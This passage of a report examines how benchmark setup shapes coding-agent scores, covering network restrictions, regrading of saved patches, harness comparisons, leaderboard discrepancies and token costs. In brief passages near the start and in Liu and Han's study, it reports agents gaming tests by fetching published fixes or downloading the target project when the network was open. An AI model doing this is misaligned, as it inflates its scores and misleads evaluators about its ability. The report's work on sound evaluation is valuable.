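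Open network access doesn't help every model equally. In the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 trials (about 5%) when the network was open, and downloaded the project it was working on in 25 of them. The model in the earlier test had copied solutions on almost half the tasks, but the rates aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different versions of the benchmark. Even so, a leaderboard that leaves the network open may reward a model for looking up answers more often than its competitors do.

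Evaluators can restrict network access more or less tightly. SWE-Bench Pro V2 lets the agent's container contact only the server that runs the model, and it turns off web tools that the harness would otherwise run outside the container. SWE-Bench Pro Verified blocks known code sites but allows access to package services. The tighter rule is harder to get around, but it prevents agents from installing software they would normally download.

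Like tight memory limits, a closed network may put models that tend to install packages at a greater disadvantage than models that write their own code. Dan and colleagues added facts to the instructions for five tasks, such as the lack of a network or the exact version of a package. A closed network suits a test of whether a model can find a fix itself, while a test of how an agent performs with normal web access needs an open network and tasks without published answers.

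Grading in the container where the agent worked is unreliable because changes outside the submitted patch can affect the result. Dan and colleagues therefore apply each patch to a fresh copy of the image and run the tests there.

### Grading saved patches again

In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that scores changed much less when an evaluator moved to a new machine or rebuilt an image than the many defects might suggest. They fixed their predictions and methods in advance, then took patches that agents had already written and regraded them under different conditions.

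One experiment tested an option that disconnects the original SWE-Bench Pro grader from the internet. The researchers took 281 patches that had passed both the official grader and their own reconstruction of it, and none failed when graded offline. However, the option changed how the reconstructed grader ran only for the 59 patches to Go projects. The other 222 were in languages for which it made no difference.

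The true failure rate could still be nearly 5% even though none of the 59 patches failed. If the rate is *r* and the patches are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *r*)^59, which falls to 5% when *r* is 4.95%. But the patches came from only 25 tasks, and patches for the same task may fail together. Counting tasks instead of patches raises the limit to 11.3%.

The experiment also excluded tasks whose reference solution failed offline, including one Go task that worked normally with its downloads available. A follow-up with 63 more Go tasks was inconclusive because one reference solution failed one of its three ordinary runs.

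Ding and colleagues did find failures in 11 Go tasks that they had chosen because the reference solution changes a package's version. They gave the offline grader a cache (a local store of packages) containing everything the reference solutions needed, and all 11 reference solutions passed. But six of 15 accepted patches from other agents failed in all three runs. These six came from four models and used package versions that weren't in the cache. All six passed when the researchers added those versions.

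This result shows that a grader can favour solutions that resemble the reference. On one task, patches from three different models failed because each used a version of the same small package that the reference solution didn't need. The usual check with the reference solution would have missed the fault. The result doesn't show how common the problem is, because the researchers picked tasks where it was likely.

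For their largest test, Ding and colleagues used 1,929 stored results from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which a coding agent rewrites its own code. The system tests each new version of the agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and each stored result is for one version on one task. The researchers graded every patch six more times, three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of one core.

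The same version of the agent came first, and the system's three variants kept their order, even with a quarter of a CPU core. Twenty-three stored results disagreed with all six new runs. Seven of these disagreements didn't recur on a second machine, so some apparent changes over time were differences between hosts. When the researchers rebuilt the images and regraded the patches with four cores, the majority result of three runs changed in 16 cases, or 0.83%.

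These rankings were hard to overturn because the gaps between scores were wide. The best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, while a change in 0.83% of results would affect fewer than two tasks. The top scores of the three variants were even further apart, at 50%, 39% and 23%. On a leaderboard where adjacent entries differ by one or two tasks, changing the same share of results could reverse their order.

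The result for a quarter of a core is compatible with what Silva and colleagues found on slow machines. They took most of their projects from earlier studies of flaky tests, and a fault that is common in such projects can still be too rare on SWE-bench Verified to change the ranking of agents whose scores are far apart.

### Why rerunning agents changes more

A saved patch doesn't change between gradings, and the grader runs the same tests on it, most of which give the same answer every time. If one test fails by accident, the error affects only that result. But when an evaluator reruns an agent, the model writes a new patch, and an accident early in the trial can affect every later step.

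If an agent has a chance θ of solving a task, two trials of that task disagree with probability 2θ(1 − θ). Under Wang's distribution, this averages *p*(1 − *p*) across all tasks, where *p* is the overall pass rate. At a pass rate of 50%, two runs would disagree on 25% of tasks. Taking the majority of three trials each time would reduce that to about 18%, still some 20 times the 0.83% that changed when Ding and colleagues rebuilt the images.

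Most of these disagreements cancel out in the total because some tasks change from fail to pass while others change from pass to fail. The repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues therefore differed by only a few points overall, even though many individual results can change between runs.

Regrading also misses any effect the setup had on the agent while it was working. If a container runs out of memory during an installation, the agent may leave no patch to grade. If a closed network leads the agent to choose a worse method, the saved patch already reflects that choice. The stability that Ding and colleagues found therefore does not contradict the 6-point effect of resources in Anthropic's experiment, in which the agents redid every task.

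Testing a new grader or image by regrading still takes little compute. Ding and colleagues' test of the offline option took 5,997 container runs but only 94 hours of container time, about a minute per run, and it needed no new model output. Patches from several models make a better test than the reference solution alone, since they can expose faults like the incomplete cache. If the change affects something agents encounter while working, such as the network or the installed packages, the evaluator has to run the agents again.

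## Experiments that swap the harness and keep the model

Experiments that keep the model fixed and change only the harness have found differences in pass rate from zero to 44 percentage points, sometimes on the same benchmark. Few of the researchers repeated any runs, and the harnesses they compared ranged from commercial products to deliberately minimal research code.

### Large differences

A harness needs connecting software, called an adapter, before it can run on a benchmark. The adapter gives the harness its task, starts it inside the container and passes the finished patch to the grader. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tests general-purpose agents on SWE-bench tasks through a shared adapter protocol. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) cite its finding that five harnesses running the same model differed by up to 27.4 points. They also cite its finding that one of those harnesses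 scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one, a difference of 54 points, or about twice the gap between the best and worst harness.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) uses workflows to test how well a harness coordinates tools, tracks its state and recovers from errors. Liu and Han report that its six harnesses, each run with the same pool of models, differed by up to 23.8 points.

Zhang and colleagues tested their Binding Constraint Thesis by pairing each of three models with each of three harnesses. They chose models that a public leaderboard ranked close together. They ran each pair twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with at most 50 steps per task. The minimal harness keeps the whole history, passes on raw error messages and doesn't retry failed tool calls. The improved harness summarises old steps, retrieves relevant ones, explains errors and retries failed calls. The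 full harness also checks each step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Gain, minimal to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 8.5 |

The variance across harnesses, averaged over the models, was 7.8 times the variance across models, averaged over the harnesses. The order of two models also reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one trial in 200.

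The two runs of each combination never differed by more than one task. With the typical variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, two runs of 100 tasks would differ by about 4 points on average, so these reruns may understate the role of chance. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain gains of 8.5 to 13 points with all three models.

A much smaller experiment used τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a company's rules. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the benchmark's four harnesses, on 15 retail tasks each. GPT-4o's average reward was 0.667 in the tool-calling harness and 0.400 in the "react" harness, a difference of four tasks. When the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the tool-calling harness with nothing changed, its average reward rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference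 of two tasks.

All three models did worst in the react harness, which hints at a real effect. When each model's best and worst harnesses are compared, 15 task results were better in the best harness and 5 were better in the worst. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, but the comparison selects the best and worst harnesses after the results are known, so the evidence is weaker than a 4% probability would normally imply.

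*Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) reports the largest differences. It tested three open-weight models, small enough to run on a single GPU, in six harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how many tasks each combination solved.

| Model | OpenHands | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | Agentless | AutoCodeRover | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
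| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 63 | 61 | 57 | 22 | 39 | 19 | 44 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 42 | 51 | 49 | 51 | 23 | 28 | 28 |
| Devstral-Small | 54 | 44 | 22 | 31 | 17 | 27 | 37 |

SWE-agent ties for first place among the harnesses when the model is GLM-4.7-Flash, but comes second to last when the model is Qwen3-Coder-Next. In 95% of its failures with Qwen3-Coder-Next, the agent got stuck in a loop or used up its budget. The harnesses had different step and time limits, which may explain part of this gap.

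### Reruns as a yardstick

Liu and Han asked whether changing the harness affects results more than rerunning the same one. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, leaving most settings at their defaults, and reran every model in at least one harness. They blocked web access because agents with DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the human-written fix in 71% of earlier trials. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, which annotators expected to take a person at least an hour. Four models also attempted the 447 easier tasks, 445 of which could be scored.

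On the hard tasks, the median share of results that changed was 13% after a rerun, 13% after a harness swap and 26% after a model swap. One harness could still be better than another if swapping to it only turned failures into passes, but the average scores rule out a large advantage. Across the seven models, the three harnesses averaged within 1.5 points of one another, and the 95% intervals exclude average differences above 5 points.

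Liu and Han also used the two Qwen models to check whether particular harnesses reliably did better on particular tasks. In 12 cases, two harnesses got different results on the same task in both runs. The same harness did better both times in five of those cases, and the better harness changed in the other seven, which is about what chance would produce.

On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. The difference was this small even though Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions are about 20 times as long as mini-SWE-agent's. The results for individual models are less precise. Of the 12 differences between two harnesses on a single model, eight had 90% intervals that stayed within 5 points.

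Only the tasks on which two runs disagree affect a paired comparison, and the hard set has about six of these. If all six favour one harness, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%. If five favour it and one doesn't, the probability is 22%, which isn't significant. Liu and Han calculate that 45 tasks give about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points. With 445 tasks, the chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points is 80%.

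Smaller differences can mislead even on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart in the first run. In the second, OpenCode led by 3.4 points, which was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Over both runs, its lead was 1.8 points, which was not significant.

### Why OpenCode did badly with one model

OpenCode trailed the most with Qwen3.8-27B, solving 70.1% of the larger set, compared with 78.2% for Claude Code and 79.3% for mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, solving 27 of 45 tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. That lead is probably an overestimate, since it is the largest of 21 differences on a small set of tasks. Over both sets combined, the lead was about 3 points.

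Part of the deficit with the Qwen model comes from OpenCode's limit of about 32,000 tokens per response. The model sometimes reasons for longer than that and is cut off before it has issued a command. When a response is cut off this way, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode ends the trial.

On the larger set, 34 of OpenCode's 447 trials ended this way. All but one failed, and in 32 of them the agent hadn't changed any code. Claude Code's cap cut off responses in 52 trials, but only one trial ended at the cutoff. With mini-SWE-agent, the model never wrote more than about 13,000 tokens in a single step.

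It isn't clear how much of OpenCode's deficit the cap explains. When Liu and Han excluded tasks where either harness had reached a limit or lost a trial, the deficit fell from 7.9 to 3.4 points against Claude Code, and from 9.2 to 4.6 against mini-SWE-agent. A more direct test suggested a smaller effect. They ran OpenCode on 73 affected tasks, twice with the old cap and twice with a cap of 131,000 tokens. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 (*p* = 0.076), which amounts to about 1.5 points on the whole set if the other tasks are unaffected.

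They also gave OpenCode the prompt that Claude Code uses to make the model continue. Six tasks improved and two got worse, which could easily be due to chance. Whether the model reached the cap varied from run to run, and over half of the trials on previously failed tasks passed even without the prompt.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison on medical tasks, treats output limits as part of the harness. That makes sense for someone choosing a product, because an OpenCode user would also lose runs to those limits. An evaluator who wants to compare models could instead raise the limits until they rarely end a trial.

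### More small differences

Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on two other kinds of work. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the 90% intervals excluded differences of more than 2 points between harnesses. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a collection of command-line tasks. Depending on the harness, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of the tasks and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. The biggest difference between harnesses was 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18. They ran each combination only once.

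For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in each of three harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. Each combination attempted all 642 tasks. GLM-5.3's scores varied by 0.9 points between harnesses and Kimi K3's by 1.7, but Inkling scored 91.6% in OpenCode and 84.1% in Pi. Inkling solved 66 tasks only in OpenCode and 18 only in Pi, so this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

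Liu and Han cite a similar pattern in Agents' Last Exam, a 2026 benchmark. Five harnesses running the same model differed by up to 4.9 points, while twelve models in the same harness differed by up to 16.8 points. Most of these results also come from single runs.

### Why the experiments disagree

Poor adapters can create large score differences, as the 54-point change in Claw-SWE-Bench shows. Even mature harnesses need work before they run properly in a benchmark's containers. OpenCode downloads its search program on first use, which fails offline, so Liu and Han installed it in advance. Dan and colleagues had to patch some container images before Pi or OpenCode would install. Both harnesses also supplied a different version of Node, which runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used, and 13 trials were lost as a result. A researcher who spends a week connecting one harness and an hour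 connecting another may be measuring the difference in effort rather than the difference between the harnesses.

Some experiments also widen the range of scores by comparing weak harnesses with mature ones. If we keep only OpenCode, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent from the study by Zhao and colleagues, the range falls from 44 points to 6 for the Qwen model and from 28 to 9 for the GLM model. Much of the original range comes from AutoCodeRover and Agentless, which guide the model through set stages. Zhao and colleagues switched off some of the testing stages in both, so these scores may understate the full versions' performance.

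Even the full harness in the grid by Zhang and colleagues may have been weak by current standards. GPT-5.4 solved 63.5% of its tasks there, while the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, running in mini-SWE-agent, solved 68% of the 490 tasks that Liu and Han could score. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the task samples differ and Zhang and colleagues limited agents to 50 steps and 4,096 tokens per response. Still, such a low score for a frontier model suggests that the harness or its limits held it back. Adding features to a weak harness can help a lot even if mature harnesses differ by less.

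Chance variation that reruns would have revealed explains some of the small and medium differences, such as those on τ-bench, but not a gap of 44 points on 100 tasks. When two agents attempt the same several hundred tasks, a paired test on a single run of each already accounts for variation between trials, as in the comparison of Inkling's harnesses. A rerun would also check for conditions that affect a whole run, such as a busy server.

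A model's strength can also affect how much it depends on the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), another study that tests combinations of models and harnesses, reports that Harness-Bench found weaker models more sensitive to the harness. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues observed an extreme case on ComtradeBench, where agents download trade records, retry failed requests and remove duplicates. Seven models submitted identical, correct data in a harness that did all this work for them. When they had to do it themselves, four still scored perfectly, GPT-4o scored 0.4 out of 1, and two scored zero.

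But a stronger model can be more sensitive to the harness than a weaker one. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long workflows in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code but only 69.8% in Codex. GLM-5.1 scored between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four harnesses, so Opus beat it by 14 points in Claude Code and trailed it by 8 in Codex. In the grid by Zhang and colleagues, GLM-5.1 had been the most sensitive of the three models. A model's sensitivity therefore depends on the tasks and on which harnesses are compared.

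These reversals are interactions between model and harness. Jason Starace pre-registered a test for such an interaction on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, fixing his plan before he collected the data. Liu and Han report that he found a significant interaction.

Training is probably one reason a model's score changes with the harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the models they were built from varied much less. Devstral-Small, which Mistral developed with the company behind OpenHands, fits this pattern. It solved 54 tasks in OpenHands and 22 in mini-SWE-agent. Model settings can matter too. When Liu and Han turned off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it answers, its score on the hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the other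 two harnesses.

### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, with three trials per task. Each model ran in Terminus 2 and in its developer's harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the team found a gap of 45.1 points between the best and worst models, compared with 8.7 points between the best and worst harnesses. They concluded that the model influences performance more than the harness does.

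The Binding Constraint Thesis concerns comparable frontier models on long tasks, so this result doesn't refute it. The eight models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-5 nano, and some of the benchmarks were question sets that need few steps. That range of ability would make the model effect large even if harnesses mattered a great deal among the best models. An 8.7-point difference between harnesses is also larger than most gaps between neighbouring leaderboard entries.

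Codex ran only with GPT models and Claude Code only with Claude models, so estimating the harness effect by comparing the two requires assuming that each would help other companies' models by the same amount. The results on PolyWorkBench make this assumption doubtful.

Zhao and colleagues tested small models, but their published scores allow a closer look at the test that Zhang and colleagues proposed. The table compares the average variance across harnesses with the average variance across models, in squared points, for three selections of harnesses.

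| Harnesses included | Variance across harnesses | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 205 | 99 |
| Without AutoCodeRover and Agentless | 148 | 123 |
| Also without SWE-agent | 67 | 116 |

With the same models and tasks, the thesis passes the test when all six harnesses are included but fails with only the last three. Liu and Han's results also count against it. Four of their models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview) had similar average scores on the hard tasks. The average variance is about 14 across harnesses and 31 across models, and chance contributes to both figures.

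Dan and colleagues attributed 2.65% of the variation in individual results to the model, 0.29% to the harness and 0.36% to their interaction. Most of the rest came from differences between tasks and variation between trials. Inkling is clearly weaker than the other two models, which increases the share attributed to the model. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 differed by less than a point on average, as did the three harnesses when run with those two models. Neither difference can be distinguished from chance.

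The choice of harness can matter more than the choice among similar models, but not always, because the effect depends on which harnesses are compared. Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode usually gave similar results on repository repairs, but moving Opus 4.8 from Claude Code to Codex lowered its PolyWorkBench score by more than 22 points.

### Tokens and money

Harnesses with similar pass rates can use very different numbers of tokens. Vats and Golev found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, roughly 1.1 to 1.5 million compared with 28,000 to 37,000. They count tokens from failed trials, since users pay for those too.

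That ratio may depend heavily on how the harnesses count tokens. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's total averages only about 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low for a harness that normally resends its instructions and the conversation with every request. Goose reports a single total, while OpenCode's totals include cached text. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in accounting may contribute to the gap.

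Liu and Han avoided this problem by calculating each trial's cost from its token counts and the developers' list prices. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per trial as OpenCode but did not solve detectably more tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

The number of steps can matter more than the size of the initial prompt. If a harness sends *P* tokens of instructions with each request and every step adds *g* tokens to the history, then *n* steps use about

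*nP* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2

input tokens. Claude Code's instructions take up about 16,600 tokens and mini-SWE-agent's about 800. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps and Claude Code 104. At the growth rates that Liu and Han measured, 1,037 and 1,308 tokens per step, the formula gives about 10.4 million tokens for mini-SWE-agent and 8.7 million for Claude Code. The smaller harness uses more because it resends a long history so many times.

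Prices reduce or enlarge these differences. Most of the history that a harness resends is already in the provider's cache. DeepSeek charges about 3% of its normal input price for cached tokens, and GLM's developer charges about 29%. With Kimi K2.6 in the grid by Zhang and colleagues, the improved harness used 28% fewer tokens than the minimal one but cost 25% more.

Token use also depends on the pairing of model and harness. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, but GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three harnesses that Dan and colleagues tested. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Next used 9.5 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 87.8 million in SWE-agent, where it often got stuck in loops.

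Liu and Han cite a study that tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness with the same model. Token use nearly doubled across the releases, with no significant gain in score.

When an evaluator limits the token budget, differences in token use between harnesses affect the score. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 82.7% to 82.9% of the larger set in all three harnesses during its first run. Liu and Han then rescored the same trials, counting as failures any that used more than about 7,900 output tokens. The pass rate fell to 53.5% in Claude Code, 49.2% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. Like the time cutoffs in *AlphaDiana*, this method assumes that agents would have worked the same way under the limit.

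## Discrepancies between public leaderboards

Public leaderboards cover more combinations of models and harnesses than any controlled experiment does. The same model often gets very different scores on them, but the tasks, limits, settings or grading may differ as well as the harness.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) comes closest to a controlled comparison, because one team runs the agents with the same software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) describes 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. Most of the harnesses were designed for a particular benchmark, but on three benchmarks the team also tried a "generalist" harness that used the same prompts and tools across benchmarks.

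HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* is a random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. HAL's model pages, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* and *GPT-5 Medium (August 2025)*, give these results for it:

| Model | SWE-agent | Generalist harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% ($506) | 34% ($128) |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 46% ($163) | 12% ($58) |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each solved 17 fewer of the 50 tasks in the generalist harness than in SWE-agent, a gap of 34 percentage points. HAL ran each of these combinations only once, and single runs on 50 tasks are unreliable: two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 in the same harness scored 54% and 68%. But the 34-point gaps are more than three times their standard errors, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain them. The SWE-agent runs also cost about four times as much for Sonnet 4.5 and three times as much for GPT-5, so some of the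 advantage may come from doing more work per task.

Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 22 points in either harness. But if one leaderboard had tested GPT-5 in SWE-agent and another had tested Sonnet 4.5 in the generalist harness, GPT-5 would have seemed 12 points better.

The developers' own figures for SWE-bench Verified put the two models much closer together. Anthropic reported 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5, averaged over ten trials in a simple harness with two tools. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives 74.9% for GPT-5, based on 477 of the 500 tasks. Counting the 23 missing tasks as failures would lower that to 71.5%. HAL's best score for Sonnet 4.5, 72% at high reasoning effort, is 5 points below Anthropic's, which could be due to HAL's choice of 50 tasks. Its best score for GPT-5 is 29 points below OpenAI's. The choice of tasks can't explain a gap that large, so the harness, the effort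 setting or some other part of the setup must have contributed.

Some models barely functioned in one of HAL's harnesses. OpenAI's o3 solved none of the 50 tasks in that harness, at a cost of $586, but solved 46% in the other. Since it could fix nearly half the bugs with one set of tools, it probably failed to operate the other set, and the score of zero is weak evidence of how well it programs.

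On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the specialised harness produced higher scores than the generalist one in 11 of 12 comparisons. But on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.5% in the generalist harness and 30.9% in Open Deep Research, a specialised harness for web research. GPT-5 scored 62.8% in Open Deep Research, so a leaderboard that used only that harness would have placed it 32 points ahead of Sonnet 4.5.

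One large gap on HAL came from leaked benchmark tasks. GPT-5 scored 52% on the airline tasks of τ-bench in a harness that shows worked examples to the model, and 30% in the generalist harness. After paying for the runs, Kapoor and colleagues had a language model read the agents' logs and discovered that the worked examples included tasks from the benchmark. They excluded that harness from their analysis.

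Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used HAL's results to compare how much models and harnesses affect scores. They predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run, then added either the model or the harness as a predictor. Adding the harness explained more of the variation in scores than adding the model. But models differ in price, so controlling for cost removes part of the difference between them. Most of the harnesses also ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate their effects from the benchmark's. The result supports the view that harnesses matter for price and performance, but it isn't a general estimate of how much they matter.

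### How CORE-Bench Hard came to be solved

In November 2025, HAL reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42% of the tasks on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The older Opus 4.1 had scored 51%. Both models ran in CORE-Agent, the harness HAL used to compare models on this benchmark. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and got 78%. The HAL team checked his results and described the episode in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

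The table combines that account with HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. For CORE-Agent, it shows each model's better result from HAL's two reasoning settings.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in tasks solved, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −4 |

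With one run each, the changes for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 could be due to chance, but a gain of 16 tasks is too large to be chance. A bigger budget doesn't explain it either, because the Claude Code run cost $87, less than the $169 for the CORE-Agent run.

The HAL team suggested two explanations. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Testing Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent without those instructions would help distinguish between the two explanations.

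The rest of the rise came from grading. HAL's grader had accepted numerical answers that fell within a range calculated from three manual runs of each paper's code. If all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers with tiny rounding differences. Other questions were vague and had more than one valid answer. After checking Opus 4.5's work by hand, the team accepted its answers on eight affected tasks. It also removed a task whose dataset was no longer online. The score rose to 95.5%, with two failures left, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

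HAL's leaderboard gives a manually corrected score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Other agents may have lost points to the same grading errors, so the automatic scores, 42.2% and 77.8%, are a better measure of the harness's effect. The errors were hard to notice when the benchmark was new because the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks.

The HAL team had assumed that models and harnesses were only loosely connected, so one harness could be used to compare all models. After this result, it began to consider choosing harnesses to suit particular models.

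### SWE-Bench Pro and SWE Atlas

Even standardized scores can come from different harnesses. Scale Labs, the research group of SWE-Bench Pro's creator, used SWE-agent to test the first models, and GPT-5 scored highest at 23.3%. CAIS also tests every model in one harness, but it uses Terminus 2. Scores are comparable within each organisation but not necessarily between the two.

Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, found three different numbers cited as the best score on SWE-Bench Pro. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, scored 61.5% on Scale's public tasks and 51.5% on its private ones. The third score, 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, came from a collection of results that developers reported themselves.

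The 10-point gap involves a single model, so it probably comes from the tasks. The private tasks may be harder, or the model may have seen some of the public answers. Claude Opus 4.1 had a smaller drop, from 22.7% to 17.8%, when Scale first released the benchmark. The 28-point gap between Muse Spark 1.1 and Opus 5.5 involves different models and different setups, so it can't be interpreted the same way.

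The same mixing affects claims about progress. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The first number matches GPT-5's result in Scale's standardized test. The second is higher than any score on Scale's leaderboard in October 2026, so it must have come from another setup. Better models surely account for much of the 57-point rise, but better harnesses, larger budgets and memorised answers may also have contributed. OpenAI and Anthropic both warned about memorisation in footnotes to their launch announcements.

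Differences between harnesses are much smaller on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which tests how well agents answer questions about a codebase. GPT-5.4 scored 40.8 in Codex and 36.3 in mini-SWE-agent, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.3 in Claude Code and 30.0 in mini-SWE-agent. Both models scored higher in their developer's harness, but recent entries on this leaderboard have margins of error of about 5 points, so neither difference is clear evidence of an advantage.

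### Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench

Gorinova and colleagues collected nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6 from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, each with a different harness.

| Harness | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| ForgeCode | 79.8 ± 1.6 |
| Capy | 75.3 ± 2.4 |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7 ± 2.6 |
| TongAgents | 71.9 ± 2.7 |
| Droid | 69.9 ± 2.5 |
| Crux | 66.9 |
| Mux | 66.5 ± 2.5 |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9 ± 2.7 |
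| Claude Code | 58.0 ± 2.9 |

The gap between the first and last of the nine harnesses is 21.8 points. If all nine were equally good, chance variation between trials would typically spread their scores over only about 4 points. Anthropic's own harness came last here, although it was by far the best for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard. A developer's own harness therefore doesn't always get the best results from its models.

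Gorinova and colleagues conclude that the spread in scores can't reflect differences in the model's capability, because every entry uses the same model. That is reasonable, but the harness may not be the only thing that differed between entries. Different organisations submitted them, and the leaderboard rows the paper reproduces don't list the reasoning effort, the harness version or the machine.

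Even the model may differ in part, because some harnesses pass some of the work to a smaller model. SWE-rebench, another leaderboard for coding agents, suspects that this affected Claude Code's position relative to Claude Opus 4.5, because Claude Code used Claude Haiku 4.5 for certain actions.

### Why leaderboards exaggerate the effect of changing harness

The top entry on a leaderboard is usually the best of several configurations that a team tried. The team may vary the prompts, tools and effort settings, then submit only the version that scores highest on the benchmark. An ordinary user who switches harnesses hasn't tuned either one for their tasks, so they shouldn't expect the gain that the leaderboard shows.

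A tuned harness's advantage may come partly from real skill at command-line work and partly from features that happen to suit the benchmark's 89 tasks and wouldn't help elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues raise the same concern about the specialised harnesses on HAL.

Submitting the best of several results inflates the score even when the tuning does nothing. Suppose a team tests ten equally good versions of an agent and submits the best result. On average, the best of ten scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the true score. The margins in the Terminal-Bench table imply a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the submitted score would be about 2 points too high. For a single run on 50 tasks at a pass rate of 50%, Wang's distribution gives a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the submitted score would be almost 8 points too high.

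Comparing the best and worst entries exaggerates the effect further. Two harnesses picked at random from the nine in the table differ by 8.1 points on average, well under half the full range of 21.8. This is still large compared with the one- or two-point differences Liu and Han found between three mature harnesses on repository repairs.

Teams chose whether to submit the nine entries, and those with poor results have little reason to do so, so the leaderboard probably underrepresents bad harnesses. It could therefore understate the benefit of choosing carefully for a user who might otherwise pick a bad one. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) counted 101 agents from 23 harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but teams chose whether to submit those too.

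Some leaderboards select which results to show. Snorkel AI's leaderboard, which measures how code quality declines as agents extend a project, shows the best version of each agent by default. It lists GPT-6 Astra at 31.6% with extra-high effort and Codex version 0.153.3, and at 29.1% with medium effort and Codex version 0.159.2. The 2.5-point gap could come from the effort setting, the Codex version, or chance.

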